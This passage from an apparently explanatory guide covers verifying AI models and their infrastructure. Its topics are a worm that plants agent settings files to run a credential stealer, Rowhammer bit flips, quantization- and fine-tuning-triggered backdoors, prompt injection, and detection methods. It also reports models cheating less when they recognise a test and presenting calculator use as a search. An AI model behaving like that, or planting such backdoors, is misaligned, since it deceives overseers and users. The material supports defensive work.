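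The provenance correctly listed Red Hat's repository as the source of the packages and included the name of the temporary branch. A user who compared that name with the normal release branch could have caught the attack. But the usual check only confirms that a package has valid provenance from the expected repository, and these packages passed it.

Checking the branch would not have stopped a related attack three weeks earlier on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attacker planted code in a store of temporary files that the genuine release job later used. SLSA (2026), the project that sets standards for provenance, notes that the resulting records named the expected repository, build script and main branch. SLSA's stricter level requires build systems to isolate jobs from one another, which would have blocked this route, but npm's built-in provenance only meets the level below.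 The jobs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure, which could have been a warning. So could a rebuild from the same source on a separate machine, which would probably have given a different result.

A valid signature proves that a file came from a particular build system or publisher and has not changed since, but not that the owner meant to release it or that the code is safe. A signature on a model checkpoint can rule out tampering between the developer and the user, but it would be equally valid if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

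Miasma soon spread without packages. On 5 June the attacker added five files to a Microsoft code repository without changing any source code. One was a program that stole passwords and keys. The other four were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, which could make those tools run the program when a developer opened the project. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. This limited the spread but also broke the deployment systems of developers who depended on one of those repositories.

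Kurmi traces the commit to an account that an attacker had already used on 19 May to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python. They appeared between 16:19 and 16:54 UTC. Someone reported them at 17:54, and Microsoft confirmed their removal ten minutes later. Yet 17 days later, the attacker apparently used the account again. Kurmi suggests that Microsoft may not have replaced all its passwords and keys, or that the worm had stolen new ones. The attacker may instead have used another person's account and forged the name on the commit.

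NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that Miasma leaves a decoy access token on infected machines and deletes the user's files if anyone revokes it. Responders replacing stolen credentials should therefore take an infected machine out of use before they revoke its tokens.

### Proving that a library cannot crash

Scanners look for known signs of malicious code, and digital signatures establish where software came from. Neither helps much with accidental flaws that nobody has noticed. To find those, developers often use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but it can never try every input.

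A mathematical proof can cover every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Such work used to take experts years, and Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library before it could complete the proof. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. A computer checks each step, so nobody needs to read them all.

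EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about 239 of the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz passes data to the libraries. They show that each compiled program will exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. Ruling out memory errors is especially valuable because attackers can often use them to run code.

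The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the 239 test programs reach. It also applies only to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program.

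In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) raise a more lasting problem, which is that a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down and the model of the computer they assumed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the software beneath it, which the proof had assumed was correct. The choice of property matters just as much. A program that stole a password and then exited normally would not have crashed, so proofs like these would not by themselves have exposed Miasma. They also don't cover what a model has learned.

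### What to check before loading a downloaded model

Someone about to load a downloaded model could work through these checks in order:

1. Reach the repository through a link on the developer's own website, and check the publisher's name. In October Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a mass of fake copies of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network at all.
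2. Choose the safetensors version and download only the files the model needs, since many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside it. Record the exact version and the hashes, and verify any signature, including the branch or release it names.
3. Read the configuration file, the chat template and any Python code, and compare them with the original developer's versions. If the download includes settings for a code editor or coding agent, inspect them before opening the folder in one.
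4. Update the software that will load the model, and leave `trust_remote_code` off unless the model needs it and someone has reviewed the code.
5. If the model exists only as pickle, run more than one scanner and load it in PyTorch's restricted mode. If PyTorch refuses, find out which function it objected to before allowing anything. Then convert the weights to safetensors.
6. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords, keys or network connection, and investigate if it tries to run another program or reach the internet.
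7. Before giving the model access to anything valuable, test its behaviour and, if possible, compare its weights with those of a trusted model, because none of the earlier checks can reveal a backdoor in them.

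## Checking for hardware and numerical faults

A model can pass every check on its files and still malfunction when it runs. The machine copies the weights into memory, and its chips do billions of calculations with them for every answer. An error in the memory or the arithmetic can change the model's behaviour without changing the checkpoint on disk, so the hash and signature remain valid.

### Chips that return wrong results

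Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The cause is often a defect in the silicon, which may produce errors only at certain input values, temperatures or voltages, or only after months of wear. In a service with many users, one faulty chip can give wrong answers to thousands of people before anyone traces the problem.

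Chips need testing after they go into service as well as before. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI arithmetic) from the clusters that ByteDance uses to train models. Only a quarter of the faults were detected before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. Some of the GPUs failed every time engineers replayed the calculation that had exposed them, while the hardest to catch failed about once in 100 million replays.

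Many programs check for values that cannot be right, such as infinity or "not a number". In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU and found that only 1% of the corrupted values were of this kind. About half had turned into zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. These tests used small programs, but in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that such checks missed most of the corruption in real training runs.

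A language model writes one token at a time, so an error at one step can grow through the rest of the answer, as *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out. Agents sometimes recover from such errors. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in a single weight before each of about 4,300 agent runs. Accuracy on a test of smart-home commands fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%.

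One of these faults had made an agent obey a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. When the team reintroduced the fault and reran the whole security test, attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, so a test of ability would not have detected the fault. However, this fault was hand-picked, and across all the random faults, the success rate of such attacks hardly changed.

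### Flipped bits in memory

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. A common 16-bit number format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. Leaving the sign aside, the value of an ordinary number is

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.01953125, for example, has E = 9 and F = 256, giving 2⁻⁶ × 1.25. In binary, 9 is 01001. If the first exponent bit flips, E becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 2¹⁰ × 1.25 = 1,280. That is 65,536 times too large, so the weight dominates its part of the calculation. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight changes by less than 0.1%. Most weights are vulnerable to the exponent flip because they are smaller than 2, and the first exponent bit of every such number is 0.

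Radiation and ageing can flip bits. An attacker can also flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim but needs no access to the model's files.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make this work on a separate graphics card. They produced eight flips across four banks (sections of memory) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, but none on an RTX 3080 or an A100. They then used the flips to attack five image-recognition models. One flip in the first exponent bit of a weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. This was the worst result from 50 attempts on different weights, but about eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

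Error-correcting memory, which was switched off in these tests, would have stopped the attack. It stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000 it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

A year later this defence was no longer sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 study. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. Two shut the GPU down, and three can pass unnoticed. With error correction on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and the team also used it to take full control of the host computer. The attack failed on the newer cards they tried and on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type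 in most large AI data centres.

NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but only as one layer of defence. According to a notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, operators should also restrict which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach and review who shares each GPU. The attack has no CVE number, and a driver update alone won't stop it, so a vulnerability scanner may give no warning. Operators need to check each card's memory type themselves.

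Researchers have shown that an attacker can also install a backdoor by flipping carefully chosen bits. *ROBBIN* (2026) explains that such attacks change the weights only in memory while the model is running, so inspecting the model beforehand can't detect them, and they leave no evidence. Memory chips differ in which bits will flip, which makes it hard to produce the right flips on a particular machine. Defenders shouldn't rely on this difficulty, though, because *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a way around it.

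### Three faults in Claude's servers

A model's answers also depend on the settings of its servers and on the compiler, the program that turns the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how faults in this software made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long ones. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users sent to the wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some had much worse service than others.

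On 25 August a configuration error reached servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and a few people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai words in the answers.

The compiler fault affected how Claude's software picks each token from a list ranked by probability. The model calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler did some of the steps in 32 bits because that was faster. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable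 tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's routine checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, and they missed all three faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as Rubey and colleagues' agents did. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to see. Users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, but its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

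Anthropic fixed the routing, undid the other two changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly slower. It also wrote evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which is probably the most useful change because a test on a separate machine could not have found the routing error.

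### What each check catches

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights on disk | Altered or damaged files | Anything that happens after loading |
| Hash of the weights in memory | Flipped bits and tampering in the running copy | Wrong arithmetic, and changes that come and go between checks |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a block | Some larger groups of flips, and wrong arithmetic |
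| Fixed test prompts with stored outputs | Faults in settings or compilers, and severe hardware faults | Rare faults, and backdoors whose trigger is not in the prompts |
| Same input on two machines | A fault in one of them | A bug that both share |
| Chip screening | Many defective chips | Faults that need particular data or conditions |

A hash of the weights in memory will rarely match the hash of the file, because the loading software may split the weights between chips or convert them to another number format. The developer should load a verified file on a trusted machine, hash the weights in memory, and compare that hash with those from other machines with the same settings. Repeating the check while the model is running would reveal a backdoor made of flipped bits, as long as the bits are still flipped. Reloading the weights would remove the backdoor, though the attacker could try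 again.

Error-correcting memory also counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in the count can mean a failing card or a Rowhammer attack, but Lin and colleagues warn that the counter on the cards they studied becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Error correction did not help with ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs because their faults were in the arithmetic circuits.

Operators screen chips for such faults by running calculations with known answers. Meta tests every machine during maintenance, once every 45 to 60 days. It also runs much shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover all its machines within days. In addition, Meta analyses software errors for signs of a bad processor core, and reports that this outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

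Screening misses some faulty GPUs, but estimates of how many vary. Zheng and colleagues say that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of them, while Lei and colleagues say that hardware diagnostic suites such as NVIDIA's detect about 70%. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a training job on 15 machines that had failed screening, and three of the machines made no errors during the job.

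Comparing machines on real work can find faults that synthetic tests miss. Zheng and colleagues built a system that does this at ByteDance. When a training run behaves oddly, the system gives two halves of the cluster the same data, compares hashes of their intermediate results, and then narrows the search to a single GPU. It has dealt with 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour. The operator of a deployed model could more simply send the same test prompts to every machine and compare the answers. Some comparisons should be between different types of chip, since machines with the same compiler bug may all give the same wrong answer.

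Test prompts should take the same route as users' requests and reach every kind of server. Even then, a small set of prompts can miss a rare fault. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a hundred independent test prompts would have had about a 45% chance of all reaching the right servers.

### Rounding and tolerances

Two healthy machines can give slightly different results because computers round numbers, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In the 16-bit format described earlier, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But adding the two 1s together first gives 2, which brings the total to 2,050.

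A model adds up thousands of products to calculate a single number, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size. Because of rounding, a different order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

One solution is to fix the order of the calculations. Ma and colleagues did this, and all their healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference meant a fault. The machines need the same type of chip, the same software and the same batches. A live service can't easily keep its batches the same, but its operator could briefly take a machine out of use to run the test.

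Otherwise the developer needs a tolerance, and should apply it to probabilities rather than the wording of answers. The test gives the model a stored text and records the log probability it assigns to each token. Suppose that in 200 runs on healthy machines, with the usual range of batch sizes, every token's value stays within 0.03 of the stored value. A tolerance of 0.05 would then cause few false alarms. To find out what it would miss, the developer can deliberately introduce faults, such as flipped bits, blocks of zeros or an old version of the software with a known bug. A separate limit on the average difference also helps, because a loss of precision may shift many tokens slightly without pushing any past 0.05. A planned change of chip, compiler or library will require new measurements.

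A loose check can also be a first step towards an exact one. Lei and colleagues start with a checksum, which tests a large multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies two small tables of numbers, or matrices:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If the chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the result would have added up to 97 instead of 93, revealing the error. With low-precision numbers, rounding alone can make the totals differ. The ByteDance system therefore computes its checksums at higher precision, then replays any suspicious calculation and compares the two results bit by bit. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by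 less than 1%.

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a detector for deployed models. When the output looks corrupted, the detector repeats part of the model's work. It suppressed up to 95% of silent corruptions and added about 4% to the running time.

If a test result is outside the tolerance, the operator should take the machine out of service, save a hash of the weights in memory, and reload them from a verified file. If the error disappears and the saved hash was wrong, the weights probably changed in memory. An error that returns only on that machine suggests a bad chip, and one that appears on every machine with the same software suggests a fault in the compiler or the settings.

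## Repeating safety tests after every change

Checking a planned change to an AI system is harder than checking for a faulty machine, because some of the answers are supposed to change. A developer who installs a new model can't just compare its output with stored output, and has to judge whether the new answers are still correct and safe. Developers usually repeat the same set of tests after every change.

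### What a test programme consists of

The core of the programme is a fixed regression set, a collection of inputs with rules for marking the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building it from the system's main tasks and past failures. The rules allow the wording to vary and are meant to catch problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals.

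Developers need a regression set because a new model can be better on average and still lose abilities. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It counted "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips from signals such as the model's confidence, but no signal was best for every task and update, so developers still have to run the tests.

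The developer can judge whether an update is worse overall by comparing how many answers flip from right to wrong with how many flip from wrong to right. Suppose 20 answers in a set of 500 go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. If the update made no overall difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 20 of the 30 would be losses about 5% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, but not certain. Some single flips matter whatever the total, such as when the updated system answers a dangerous request it used to refuse.

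In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend a separate threshold for each kind of risk, so that gains in one area can't hide losses in another. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of its database code passes the tests, that all its structured data is correctly formatted, and that it produces no security violations. An update that misses any threshold is held for review. They tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but structured output often broke.

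Regression sets cover only problems that somebody thought to include. Automated attack tools add a wide range of known attacks. The open-source scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, has a library of "probes" that send a model attack prompts, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract private data. Its "detectors" check the responses for signs that an attack worked, and the tool reports a failure rate for each probe. A rise in a probe's failure rate after an update is easy to see, but detectors can be wrong, so someone should read a sample of the responses.

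Human red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, can find attacks that no library contains. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. Despite this improvement, the testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tried.

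Red teams also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls some of these "natural Trojans". For example, a model may have learned to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows had grass in them. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

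### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts differ from what users type, so some developers also replay real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones. After the release, OpenAI grades real traffic the same way to check its forecasts.

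The team compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

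Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for replay, because it was an unplanned weakness that first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed traffic with that model, an automated audit found the behaviour, so replay would probably have revealed it before release.

Recent models often recognise artificial tests. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Passing an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. Replaying conversations as tests reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but replayed conversations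 only 5.1% of the time, about the same rate as for real conversations.

Replaying an agent's work takes more care, since the agent might send the same email or delete the same file again, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. Developers without much traffic can replay public collections of conversations. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic.

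### When to run the tests again

Any change that can affect the system's behaviour should start a new run:

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The new model may fail where the old one succeeded |
| Fine-tune or adapter | Training for one job can weaken refusals or activate a dormant backdoor |
| Compression | Rounding changes the weights |
| Prompt template or system instructions | The same question reaches the model as different text |
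| New tool or permission | A wrong answer can become a harmful action |
| Library, compiler or chip | The arithmetic may change, and so may the default settings |
| Document collection that the model searches | New documents can contain errors or malicious instructions |

Returning to an older version is also a change, so a developer who rolls back an update in an emergency should expect some tasks to break. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one of the prompts tested, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

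A sensible schedule would be to run the regression set after every change, and add the attack tools and replay when a change alters the model or its instructions. Human red teaming is slow and expensive, so it is probably best kept for new models and for tools that give an agent more power.

Customers of a hosted model also need to run tests on a regular schedule, because the supplier may change the model without telling them. Chishti and colleagues cite a study that found the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could have been chance.

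Even an announced upgrade can break an application whose prompts were written for the old model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a search product from the company Tursio that passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, it passed 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. These drops are small, but without the tests, customers would have found the failures first.

### Testing the version that ships

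Developers often test a model in one form and release it in another. The most common reason is compression, also called quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. Two models can therefore differ in billions of weights and behave differently, yet become identical after compression.

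An attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when a user compresses it. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* with two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The backdoor was meant to swap the words for friends and enemies in military messages. At full precision, neither model swapped any of these words in the test. In an 8-bit format, one model swapped 56% of them and the other 83%. In a 4-bit format, the figures were 82% and 85%.

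The messages were artificial and probably more regular than real ones, which may have made the payload easier to teach. The compressed models scored two to six points lower on a 100-point measure of general translation quality, which a strict quality test might have caught. Once the model is compressed, the payload needs no secret phrase, so a defender can trigger it without knowing one. If a model swaps words for friends and enemies 80% of the time, ten independent tests containing one such word each have only about a one in ten million chance of missing the fault. This works only if the tests include those words and the developer runs them on the compressed model.

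Results from testing one compressed version may not apply to another. Dardini and colleagues also tested backdoors designed for the 8-bit format in several 4-bit formats. One model swapped 46% of the words in one 4-bit format and only 5% in two others. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a similar attack on compression to GGUF, so the danger extends to models that people run on personal computers. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker supplies only an adapter for a genuine base model and doesn't know how the user will compress the model. Testing the base model alone would miss the problem, so the developer has to test the combination that users will get.

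Fine-tuning can also trigger a planted behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models so that a planted behaviour would appear only after a user fine-tuned them on data the user chose. In one experiment, jailbreaks worked on 3.1% of attempts against the altered model, compared with 4.4% against the original. After the altered model was fine-tuned on an ordinary set of maths problems, jailbreaks worked on 94.7% of attempts.

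The original model's figure also rose, to 24.2%, when the team fine-tuned it on the same problems. So fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attacker, which is reason enough to repeat the safety tests. A developer who sees such a rise could fine-tune a trusted model on the same data to find out how much of the increase is normal.

Ability tests run before the fine-tuning would have given little warning. Gloaguen and colleagues used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool from EleutherAI that runs standard benchmarks and marks the answers automatically. The altered model scored 74.7% on a science test, compared with 67.9% for the original. It did worse in maths, scoring 56.4% compared with 68.5%, but a buyer who had never seen the original's scores would have had no reason to be suspicious.

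The choice of training data affects the result too. Another model was altered to advertise a product after fine-tuning. It advertised the product in 65.3% of its answers after training on the maths problems, but in only 0.6% after training on a set of general instructions. A base model that passes safety tests after one fine-tune may therefore still fail them after another. The same kind of attack works on other types of model, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one for models that process images.

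To make sure the tested version is the one that ships, the developer can hash the final files after any compression or merging of adapters, test those files, and release them only if the hashes still match. The developer should also record the prompt template, settings and library versions. The tests should go through the live service or a close copy of it. Williams and colleagues found that their largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, and much less from changes in what users asked.

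### What a clean run proves

Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.03% of inputs like those tested. If it passes only ten tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level (the approximation gives 30% because it is rough for so few tests). A rule that allows no security violations therefore becomes stricter as the number of tests increases.

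The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and similar to what the system will meet in use. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one test than to a thousand. A regression set is also a poor basis for the calculation, because the developer has probably been fixing the system until it passes. Replayed traffic fits the assumptions better, but ruling out rare failures still takes very large samples. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the same formula, ruling out a failure at that rate would take about 600,000 replies without a failure.

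A backdoored model can easily satisfy the bound, because even a trigger shorter than Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" is impractical to guess. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token triggers, which would take about 4,000 years to try at 1,000 prompts a second. If each of the 10,000 tests had begun with a different random set of three tokens, the chance of hitting the trigger would have been one in 12.5 billion. The bound is correct, since the model's failure rate on such inputs is far below 0.03%, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail at any time.

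Longer prompts help a little if the trigger works anywhere in the text, since a 1,000-token prompt contains 998 three-token sequences. Some triggers are also easier to find because they work when only partly present. Blind testing is still impractical, because ordinary text repeats common phrases and an attacker will choose an uncommon one. Reese and colleagues note that a trigger may also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to search for. Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, so it isn't safe to assume that it has.

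Some triggers may never occur in a test set. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built speech-recognition models that changed their output when the actress Judi Dench spoke, using as little as two minutes of real recordings of her voice. The backdoor in one model, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, worked on 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and was activated by mistake on 1.7% of recordings of other people. Testing with thousands of other speakers would almost certainly not reveal that her voice was the trigger, and a written transcript wouldn't either, because it doesn't record how a voice sounds.

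An ordinary regression test could still have hinted that something was wrong with that model. Its word error rate roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%, on a benchmark it had not seen in training. For the second model, NVIDIA's Parakeet, the rate rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%, which a developer might well accept, yet the backdoor worked on 97% of Dench's recordings.

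## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

No developer could test a speech model with every voice, but training the model to respond to one particular voice changes its weights. A defender who has those weights and a trusted copy of the model from before the change can compare the two instead of guessing at triggers. Researchers call this model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares methods for finding differences in the weights, in the activations (the numbers a model calculates while it processes text), or in the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.

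If the two models should be identical, comparing their hashes is enough. A fine-tune is harder to check because it should differ from its base, and nearly all of the difference is usually harmless.

### Statistics of the weights

Much of the groundwork came from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the standards agency NIST tested the detectors in rounds on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. A second phase began in 2022 and covered more kinds of AI as well as backdoor removal. The final report appeared in January 2026.

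The programme's two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that sets off its backdoor. Weight analysis reduces each model to a list of statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and how widely the weights vary. Many detectors also use the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns in its input.

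The defender calculates these statistics for many models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new model is then quick and needs no prompts. In six of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give running times, one such detector checked all the models in less than an hour.

The table shows the ROC-AUC of that detector and of a simpler one, a linear classifier that works directly on selected weights. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

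| Round | Models' task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | Detecting malware | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Learning by trial and error | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Learning by trial and error | 0.95 | 0.89 |
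| 17 | Detecting malware | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Detecting malware | 0.72 | – |

Most of these scores are excellent, but a detector that did well in one round could fail in another, even on the same task. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in the first object-finding round but did no better than chance in the second, round 13. Another detector scored 0.93 in that round, so those backdoors were detectable.

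When the team subtracted a trusted reference model's weights from those of every suspect, the linear classifier's score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. Models that started from different random weights are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. On one set of small digit-reading models trained from scratch, the linear classifier scored only 0.54. Sorting each layer's weights by value before comparing them raised this to 0.87. But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful when models share a base. On one set of image models from round 11, sorting cut the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

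Weight analysis tends to become less accurate as models grow. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor needs large changes to individual weights, which stand out. A large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes, especially if its normal task is easy. Larger models also have more statistics to measure, so the classifier needs more examples, and each example requires training a whole model. Reese and colleagues caution that differences between architectures complicate the comparison, but conclude that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

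### Scanning adapters

Adapters should be the easiest files to check, because an adapter contains only the difference from the base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Storing a full change to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would take 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 instead stores two matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is the change. Together they contain 131,072 numbers.

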